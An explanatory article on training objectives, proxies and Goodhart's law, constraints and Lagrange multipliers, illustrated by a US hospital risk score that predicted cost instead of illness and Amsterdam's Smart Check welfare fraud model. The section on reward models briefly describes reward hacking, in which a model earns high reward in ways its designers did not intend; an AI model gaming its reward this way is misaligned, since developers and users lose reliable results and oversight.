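# Objective functions with fairness and safety constraints in AI

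## What a training objective leaves out, and what a constraint adds

An objective function is the quantity that an AI system is trained to maximise or minimise, such as the number of correct predictions on past cases or a score for how much people like a chatbot's answers. Developers usually pick something they can compute from data they already have, and it seldom covers everything that they, or the people the system affects, care about. A system can therefore do well on its objective and still make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, or cause harm that the objective doesn't measure. One remedy is a constraint, a limit that the trained system must satisfy, such as a maximum gap in error rates between groups. Zhang (2026) explains in *Optimisation Problems in Constrained Machine Learning* that accuracy on test data does not capture unfairness, leaks of private data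 or vulnerability to deliberate attack, and that once developers care about these as well, an unconstrained optimisation problem becomes a constrained one.

### How training changes a model

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online textbook, compares them to knobs. Training usually begins with the knobs at random settings. The training program takes some examples with known answers, turns the knobs so the model does slightly better on them, and repeats this many times.

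An objective function measures how well a model performs as a single number. Most objectives in machine learning measure error, so lower is better, and practitioners also call them loss functions. The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as *a* times its floor area, and the only example is a house with area 1 and price 3. At *a* = 1 the prediction is off by 2, so the squared error is 4. At *a* = 1.1 the squared error would be 3.61, so gradient descent raises *a*.

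A metric is any number that developers use to train a system or judge how well it does. They often judge a system by a different metric from the one they train it on. For a yes-or-no prediction, the natural metric is the error rate, the fraction of cases the model gets wrong. But slightly adjusting one parameter usually changes no predictions, so the error rate stays the same and gives gradient descent no direction. Developers therefore train on a smoother substitute, such as a loss that falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer, and compute the error rate afterwards.

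Developers also compute the evaluation metric on different data. A model can memorise its training examples, much as a student can memorise the practice questions for an exam, so developers hold back a test set that is not used in training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* distinguishes the goal of the optimisation algorithm, which is to reduce error on the training data, from the goal of learning, which is low error on data the model has not yet seen. Developers can still optimise the test score without using it in training, for example by training fifty versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest.

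### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Most metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people want. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. Each is related to what people value but doesn't capture all of it.

Such relationships tend to break down when somebody relies on them, as the British economist Charles Goodhart pointed out about monetary policy in the 1970s. As Goodhart (2006) restates Goodhart's law, a pattern that economists have seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it as a means of control. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities.

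*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI models. A benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it is meant to detect. That correlation weakens when the training data include the test questions, when developers report only their good results, or when they tune a model to the tastes of the people who rate it.

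The amount of damage depends on how the proxy differs from the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes two regimes among outcomes with the very highest proxy scores. In weak Goodhart, large discrepancies between proxy and goal are common enough that the correlation between the two shrinks towards zero among these outcomes, and further optimisation gains nothing. In strong Goodhart, extreme discrepancies are even more common, so the correlation turns negative and pushing the proxy higher makes the expected result worse.

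### An objective that omits something people value

For example, a team might have ten units of effort to split between two activities, x and y. The metric is x alone, but the true value of the work is √x + √y. The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first unit of effort on x adds 1 to the true value, and the tenth adds only 0.16.

Maximising the metric puts all ten units into x, giving a split of (10, 0) and a true value of √10, or 3.16. The best split is (5, 5), with a true value of 4.47. The metric can still be a useful guide for a while. If the team starts at (1, 1) with eight units idle, the true value is 2, and putting the idle units into x raises it to 4 at (9, 1). After that, any further gain in x must come from y, and moving the last unit from y to x lowers the true value to 3.16.

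Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lowest possible value. The true utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources are limited by a cost function that is also strictly increasing in every attribute and must stay below a ceiling. The designer's objective depends on only some of the attributes, and is continuous and strictly increasing in those. The system changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as the resources allow.

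Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value there. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. The system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would rise, so the process could not have settled there. In the effort example, L is 2, the cost is x + y with a ceiling of 10, the omitted attribute is y, and its lowest value is 0.

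As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say, driving an attribute to its minimum need not be a disaster, and their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. This roughly means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete objective of the kind described and every level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility down to that level or below. The result does not depend on which optimisation algorithm the system uses.

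"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content to users with limited attention. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. In this example, if the objective includes only two of these four, true utility ends up lower than it started, whichever two are chosen.

Neth accepts the first theorem but finds the second less useful than it looks. One problem is its proviso about how far an attribute can fall. In the effort example, y cannot go below zero, so the harm stops at 3.16, and a team that started from (1, 1) ends up better off. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function that has a worst possible level, although proxies clearly fail in such cases too. For these cases, Neth proposes the simpler condition that some omitted attribute is above its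 minimum today and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than before.

The effort example meets that condition whenever the team already spends all ten units and puts some into each activity. The square of √x + √y is x + y + 2√(xy), which equals 10 + 2√(xy) for such a team and is at most 10 when y is zero. This result is probably the more practical of the two, since it compares the outcome with the status quo. It covers only where optimisation ends, though, and doesn't show how soon the losses begin.

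### Constraints, penalties and the Lagrange multiplier

Designers seldom know the true value as a formula, so they usually cannot put √x + √y into the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider holding every omitted attribute at its present level, or revising the objective repeatedly as the world changes. With a constraint, designers need only a rough idea of how much y is enough. If the team maximises x while keeping y at 2 or more, the result is (8, 2), with a true value of √8 + √2, or 4.24. This recovers about four fifths of the difference between 3.16 and 4.47. The team must still measure y, however, and difficulty of measurement is often why people use a proxy.

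A more common alternative is a penalty, an amount that developers subtract from the objective for unwanted behaviour, with a weight fixed in advance. In the example, they could subtract *w* for every unit of effort that does not go into y, which leads to the same choices as maximising x + *w*y. Since x and y add up to 10, this quantity equals 10*w* + (1 − *w*)x. If *w* is below 1, it grows with x, and the best split is (10, 0). If *w* is above 1, it shrinks as x grows, and the best split is (0, 10). If *w* is exactly 1, every split scores the same, so no weight makes (8, 2) the single best split.

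| Objective | Resulting split (x, y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| x | (10, 0) | 3.16 |
| x + 0.9y | (10, 0) | 3.16 |
| x + 1.1y | (0, 10) | 3.16 |
| x, with y at least 2 | (8, 2) | 4.24 |
| √x + √y | (5, 5) | 4.47 |

The jump depends on the straight-line trade-off, in which gaining one unit of y always means giving up one unit of x. If the limit were instead that x² + y² may not exceed 100, each further unit of y would mean giving up more x than the last, and a weight of about 0.2 would lead to a split of roughly (9.8, 2). Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that when a problem is convex, meaning broadly that its trade-offs are straight or bend as in this example, some fixed weight makes the constrained solution one of the best choices, possibly tied with others. If the trade-off bends the other way, there may be no such weight.

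One example is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below a limit. Suppose the limit is replaced by a penalty, so that the objective becomes cos(x) plus a weight times sin(x). A weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin(x) exceeds the limit. A weight above 1 gives x = 0, where sin(x) is far lower than necessary and cos(x) is at its maximum. At a weight of exactly 1, both endpoints are optimal, but the solution the designer wanted is not. Deep learning problems are rarely convex, and nobody can tell in advance which way the trade-off curve bends near the desired limit.

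A penalty on the shortfall alone behaves better. If the team loses *w* for each unit that y falls below 2, and nothing once y reaches 2, then any *w* above 1 leads to (8, 2). Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. This kind of penalty includes the required level, 2, whereas x + *w*y includes only the rate of exchange between x and y.

The Lagrange multiplier is a weight on a constraint. The training program adjusts it during training to meet a limit that the designers choose. In the effort example, the training objective becomes x + λ(y − 2), where λ is the multiplier and starts at zero. After each step, the program raises λ if y is below 2 and lowers it if y is above 2, but never below zero. At the solution λ is 1, which means that raising the requirement from 2 to 3 would reduce x by one unit.

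The straight-line trade-off causes a problem here too. While λ is below 1, the best response is (10, 0), which leaves y short by 2, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the best response is (0, 10), which puts y 8 above the requirement, so λ falls four times as fast as it rose. The split keeps jumping between these extremes, with about four rounds at (10, 0) for each round at (0, 10). The average split is (8, 2), although no individual round produces it.

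Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a task where an agent moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much of the rest as possible in the remaining one. No fixed weighting of rewards can guarantee that the agent learns to do this. Continually updating the multipliers produces movements that meet the requirements over the long run, but a developer who stops the updates can never be sure of keeping a good policy. They therefore let the multipliers keep changing while the agent is in use. Ramirez and colleagues instead damp the multiplier's swings, and this recovered the right answer to the cosine problem at every limit they tried.

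They also compared the two approaches on a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average within one percentage point of the target. The multiplier did so with 15 of the 20 adjustment sizes tested. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, so the experiment is better evidence about how hard it is to find one than about what a fixed weight can achieve.

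Supporters of constraints also argue that they improve accountability. An outsider can check a limit such as "a gap of at most two percentage points", and loosening it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Penalties are better suited to preferences that have no sensible threshold. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data, and penalties share this weakness.

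### Counting the errors of a yes-or-no prediction

A fairness constraint limits a number, and for systems that flag people for things like extra medical care or a fraud investigation, that number usually comes from counting errors. A true positive is a person the model correctly flags, and a false positive is a person it wrongly flags. A true negative is a person the model correctly does not flag, and a false negative is a person it should have flagged but did not. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true.

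Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a journalistic investigation, sets out several ways to turn these counts into a measure of fairness. Three of them have confusingly similar names:

- The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those who should not be flagged: FP / (FP + TN).
- The false positive share is the share of people wrongly flagged among everyone in the group: FP / total.
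- The false discovery rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those the model flags: FP / (FP + TP).

The choice of measure matters because the same model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose two groups of 100 people have different base rates, and in each group a model flags 80% of the people it should flag and 20% of the people it should not.

| | Group A | Group B |
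|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 10 | 16 |
| True negatives | 40 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive share | 10% | 16% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 50% |

The model has the same false positive rate in both groups, but its false discovery rate differs between them, and half of its flags in group B are wrong. The ratio of wrong flags to right flags in a group is FPR × (1 − b) / (TPR × b), where FPR is the false positive rate, b is the base rate (the fraction of people who should be flagged), and TPR is the fraction of those people the model catches. If two groups have the same FPR and TPR but different base rates, this ratio must differ between them unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

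When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot close every fairness gap at once, so whoever sets the constraint has to decide which error matters most. Someone worried about innocent people would look at the false positive rate, and someone who wants a flag to mean the same thing in every group would look at the false discovery rate. A model that becomes more accurate for both groups can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that narrowing the gap on one measure will always widen it on another.

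### Reward models and language models

For a chatbot there is often no correct answer to count errors against, so developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a score (the reward signal) and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In the basic method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers first train a language model, a system that generates text piece by piece, to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of which answers are better and use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts such judgements as a number. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to raise the scores. The judgements can also come from another AI system, and for tasks such as mathematics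 or programming an automatic check can supply the reward. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and optimising it too much can make answers worse or lead to reward hacking, in which the model gets a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They also often combine several reward signals in a weighted sum, which has the same form as x + *w*y and likewise guarantees no minimum for any of them.

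## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for patients with complex health needs. The programmes offer more attention from dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments, meant to prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. Because these services are expensive, health systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used tools. According to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of SCAN Health Plan slides on the study, that tool alone scores 70 million patients a year.

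At the hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it prompted their primary-care doctor to consider enrolling them. This procedure assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so choosing patients becomes a prediction problem.

The developers chose a patient's total medical spending over a year as the target, or label, which is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs. The developers left out race, which was the closest the design came to a fairness constraint.

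Cost was a convenient target because insurers already record it for every patient and sicker people usually cost more, whereas there is no single precise measure of health. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so its review could not have revealed a fault in that target.

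### Black and White patients with the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective function, along with the patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely get this much access to a commercial product. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015 and covered about 100,000 patient-years (one patient's data for one calendar year).

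The researchers compared each patient's score with their health in the year the score was supposed to predict. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers used earlier medical studies to calculate that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

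To estimate how many places this disparity affected, the researchers simulated a different selection. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and gave the White patient's place to the Black patient if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

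The second figure measures the size of the disparity but is a poor forecast of what a repaired algorithm would do. The simulation used patients' actual health, information no algorithm has in advance. It also replaced White patients only with Black patients, never with sicker White patients who had also missed the threshold.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, the measure its developers had chosen. A given score corresponded to roughly the same spending for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

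However, spending did not reflect illness equally for Black and White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insured people can still lack transport, time off work or child care. Obermeyer and colleagues also give lower trust in the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients as possible reasons. They cite a randomized trial in which Black patients assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

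A comparison of total spending would have missed this shortfall. Black patients in the sample were considerably sicker than White patients, so they cost more overall, at $8,442 against $7,540 a year.

A simplified example shows why predicting cost more accurately doesn't help. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. Even if the model predicts cost perfectly, the programme will admit White patients with four conditions, but Black patients only once they have five, because a Black patient with four has a predicted cost of $6,400.

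### Why equalising cost errors would not have repaired it

If the developers of this perfect model constrain the gap between the two groups' errors in predicted cost, the model satisfies the constraint however strict it is, because every error is zero. The Lagrange multiplier stays at zero, so the constraint has no effect on training. Error rates are just as misleading, because if the people who "should" be flagged are those who will cost at least $8,000, the model has no false positives or false negatives in either group.

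Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, writes the problem as a difference between the need that people care about, Y\*, and the label that stands in for it, Ỹ. If f is the model's prediction, and all three are in the same units, then the average error about need in a group g splits into two parts:

E[f − Y\* | g] = E[f − Ỹ | g] + E[Ỹ − Y\* | g]

The first part is the error in predicting the label, which a constraint on cost errors can equalise between groups. The second is the label's bias, which in Autor's account is negative for Black patients and positive for White patients. This second part does not contain f, so changing the model cannot alter it, and the whole difference in label bias remains even when the first part is equal in both groups.

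In the real data, equalising the errors exactly would have raised Black patients' scores only slightly. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost about 4% more than White patients, but at the enrolment threshold Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions.

A rule that the software must select the same fraction of each group would have harmed Black patients by reducing their share of those selected. They made up 11.9% of patient-years but 17.7% of those automatically identified for the programme. A constraint could have worked if it had required groups with the same score to be equally ill. But developers would need data on patients' health to impose it, and they could use those data to train the model to predict health instead.

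Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem performance-invariant bias in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, because the model can perform equally well for each group while the people it selects differ. They distinguish it from bias in which a model makes more mistakes about one group, which more data from that group may reduce. More data on costs would only have made the hospital's score better at predicting costs.

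### Training on a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, and another predicted avoidable cost, defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They held back a third of the data from training and tested the models on it.

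The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns show the percentage of all costs or conditions in the test data that those patients accounted for.

| Training target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
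| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at identifying the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences were modest, at most 4.4 percentage points in any of the middle columns. The share of patients who were Black nearly doubled from the first row to the last. A team that compared only predictive performance could easily have treated the choice of target as a technical detail.

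Doctors' judgement did not make up for the score's use of cost as its target. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their work. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the existing inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

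This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the disparity, since the rest of the system stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the new score would find the patients the programme could help most. The test counted chronic conditions, and a score trained partly on health was likely to do well on it. The count is also only a proxy for health, because diagnoses come from medical records and people who seldom see a doctor may have unrecorded conditions. In 2019 the researchers and the company were still working on a broader measure of health, which they hoped to include in a later version. The researchers also offered to help remove bias from other health algorithms for free, according to *Research Insights*, a page from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

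### If the programme exists to save money

The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. A hospital that presents the score as a measure of need therefore can't justify predicting cost solely by arguing that the programme is partly meant to reduce spending. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice to predict cost was reasonable on its face.

Total cost is also a doubtful target for a programme meant only to save money. A patient may be expensive because of treatment that extra nursing would not prevent. Care management saves money mostly by preventing crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. The spending it can reduce is closer to what the researchers called avoidable cost. In their comparison, the model trained on avoidable cost identified patients who accounted for 21.5% of that cost, compared with 18.7% for the model trained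 on total cost. Black patients made up 21.0% of the group identified by the avoidable-cost model and 14.1% of the group identified by the total-cost model.

The objection has more force when the choice is between avoidable cost and chronic conditions. Switching to chronic conditions would raise the Black share of selected patients again, to 26.7%, but those patients would account for only 18.2% of avoidable costs. A programme with a strict savings goal could therefore defend using avoidable cost. But not every emergency visit is preventable, and the ideal target would be the amount that enrolment saves for each patient. Estimating this requires evidence about what would have happened without the programme, which ordinary cost records don't directly provide.

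Under American law, a policy that harms one protected group more than another can be lawful if it is necessary for a legitimate business interest, but generally not if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists and applied it to this hospital's algorithm. Their method searches for a better algorithm on one part of the data, then uses the rest to check that any improvement is unlikely to be chance. They found that large gains in fairness were possible without losing accuracy. Someone must still choose the outcome against which accuracy is measured, so the test cannot settle whether the hospital should pursue savings or health.

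### Later work on choosing a target

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the case using synthetic patient records released by the original researchers. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the observed 1.36. But among patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, about a third of the data, the score predicted 0.78 too few. Nearly half of the Black patient-years fell into this group, compared with a third of the White ones. Within the group, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

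They then compared two simple models that differed only in their target. Training on illness instead of cost reduced the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. It also removed a difference between women and men that the 2019 study had not focused on. The cost model had overestimated the number of conditions by 0.73 more for women than for men. These numbers come from the synthetic records and may not match the original patients exactly.

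Gulamali and colleagues developed AEquity, a tool for comparing targets before anyone builds the full model. It estimates how much data an algorithm needs to learn the patterns in each group. A large difference between groups suggests that the same label describes different kinds of patients. Using 1,024 patients from this case, they found a clear difference between Black and White patients labelled high-risk by total cost, but no detectable difference when the label was based on chronic conditions. The tool can only rank the targets people give it, and similarity between groups doesn't prove that a target measures need.

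*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes another test, which checks whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than something it should not be predicting, such as race. In a university admissions example, the model passed for gender, but the test could not establish the same for race. Coston argues that when a model fails, developers should reconsider the target, or even whether the task suits prediction at all, whereas a failed fairness metric often leads them to add a penalty and retrain. The hospital's score might well have passed, since a score can predict illness better than it predicts race and still understate illness in one group.

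Developers increasingly ask language models to write this kind of software. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested for a different flaw in the target by giving 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a version of the same synthetic data and asking for code to guide enrolment. If the programme works, past participants cost less than they would have without it, so a risk model trained on their records may underestimate what similar patients will cost without it. One remedy is to train only on patients outside the programme, if the records capture the relevant differences between them and the participants.

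Without a hint, the six older models corrected for this in none of their 180 responses, and the five newer ones did so in only 3 of 150. In another 60, the newer models mentioned the problem but left it in the code. A plain description of how enrolment affects costs raised the success rate to 57% for the older models and 99% for the newer ones. Fewer than 1% of the records came from enrolled patients, so the flaw would probably have had little effect in this dataset.

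The experiment used cost as the outcome, so it did not test whether a language model would question that choice. Human analysts may not question it either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the researchers had randomly instructed their AI agent to favour.

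## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

The designers of the hospital score left out race but did nothing else about fairness. Amsterdam chose a fairness target for its welfare fraud model before the model affected anybody, tested the model against that target, and cancelled the project when the city could not show that the model was fair.

The model, called Smart Check, screened welfare applications and picked out those worth investigating. Caseworkers had been doing this by hand, passing suspicious applications to investigators who could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

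Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, when the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a higher share of them. It also wanted the model to outperform caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), a summary of the Dutch newspaper's investigation, gives the main purpose as preventing debt, because people who receive too much in benefits have to pay it back.

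### Inputs and labels

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit applications and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff could see what raised a score. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

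The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, describes three steps after an application was flagged. One employee would check whether it really deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision about benefits.

The labels came from 3,400 past investigations, and the model learned to predict which applications staff had judged "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records could reproduce past prejudices. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to rate that group's applications as riskier.

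Smart Check was also trained on people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, although it was meant to screen everyone who applied. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

### Choosing which error to equalise

In *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam advises its developers to identify which groups a system might harm and how, and then choose a fairness measure on that basis. The Smart Check team was worried about pointless investigations, so the city decided to equalise the false positive share, meaning that wrongful investigations would fall on each group in proportion to its size. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the model's predictions.

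Lighthouse Reports, which audited the model, sometimes writes "false positive rate" where the city's measure was the false positive share. The two are connected by the base rate, b:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − b)

If base rates differ, wrongly flagging the same share of each group therefore produces different false positive rates. Suppose a model wrongly flags 15% of all applicants in each of two groups, whose base rates are 47% and 60%. People with sound applications make up 53% of the first group and 40% of the second, so the false positive rates are 28% and 37.5%. The model meets the city's target exactly, yet people with sound applications are more likely to be flagged if they belong to the second group. The gap is much smaller when few applications deserve investigation. With base rates of 5% and 9%, the false positive rates would be 15.8% and 16.5%.

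Requiring equal shares also does not limit the number of wrongful investigations. A model that wrongly flags 30% of each group meets the target as well as one that wrongly flags 3% of each.

### The first model's errors

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

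The team also measured its caseworkers' errors, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system. Caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how reporters instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The reporters had to place some trust in the officials, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. The first four rows below are the published figures for the first model, and the last two are calculated from them.

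| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% |

The model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants, which was 25.86% of the Dutch applicants it should not have flagged. Applicants it should not have flagged therefore made up 13.70 / 0.2586, or 53.0%, of all Dutch applicants. The other 47.0% were worth investigating, and this is the Dutch base rate. The model flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants in total, so it rightly flagged 34.58 − 13.70, or 20.88%, which is 44.4% of those worth investigating. The same steps give the non-Dutch figures.

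The reported 30% difference is the ratio of the false positive shares, 17.68 / 13.70, or 1.29. The ratio of the false positive rates is much larger, at 1.70. The disadvantage reverses on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The base rates of 47% and 60% are close to those in the training data but far above what caseworkers found in ordinary applications, so the table is a poor basis for estimating how many errors the model would make in daily use.

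### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A group's ratio of wrong flags to right flags is FPR × (1 − b) / (TPR × b), where TPR is the true positive rate. It is also FDR / (1 − FDR), and setting the two equal gives:

FPR = b / (1 − b) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an equivalent identity in 2017, in work on tools that predict reoffending. It gives 25.9% for Amsterdam's Dutch applicants (0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444) and 43.9% for non-Dutch applicants (1.482 × 0.5 × 0.592).

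If developers retrained the model until both groups had a false discovery rate of 35% and a true positive rate of 50%, the last two factors would be the same for both groups. The first would still be 0.888 for Dutch applicants and 1.482 for the others, so their false positive rates would be 24% and 40%, respectively. The non-Dutch false positive rate would be 1.67 times the Dutch one whatever values the developers chose for the two equalised measures.

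However, all three measures can be equal if the base rates are equal, if the model never flags anyone wrongly, or if every flag is wrong.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Suppose a score is calibrated in each group, so that among people with a score of 0.3, 30% are worth investigating. The average score in a group must then equal its base rate, b. If people worth investigating average p and people with sound applications average n, then bp + (1 − b)n = b, which rearranges to n = (1 − p) × b / (1 − b). With p at 0.7 in both groups, people with sound applications would average 0.27 in a group with a base rate of 47%, and 0.45 in a group with a base rate of 60%. Both groups can have the same p and the same n only if their base rates match or the score predicts perfectly, with p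 at 1 and n at 0.

These theorems rule out closing every gap completely, but more accurate predictions can still narrow them all. Suppose a better model made half as many mistakes of each kind in each group, with the base rates unchanged. Every gap in the published figures would shrink:

| Gap between groups, in percentage points | First model | Half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 15.6 |
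| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |

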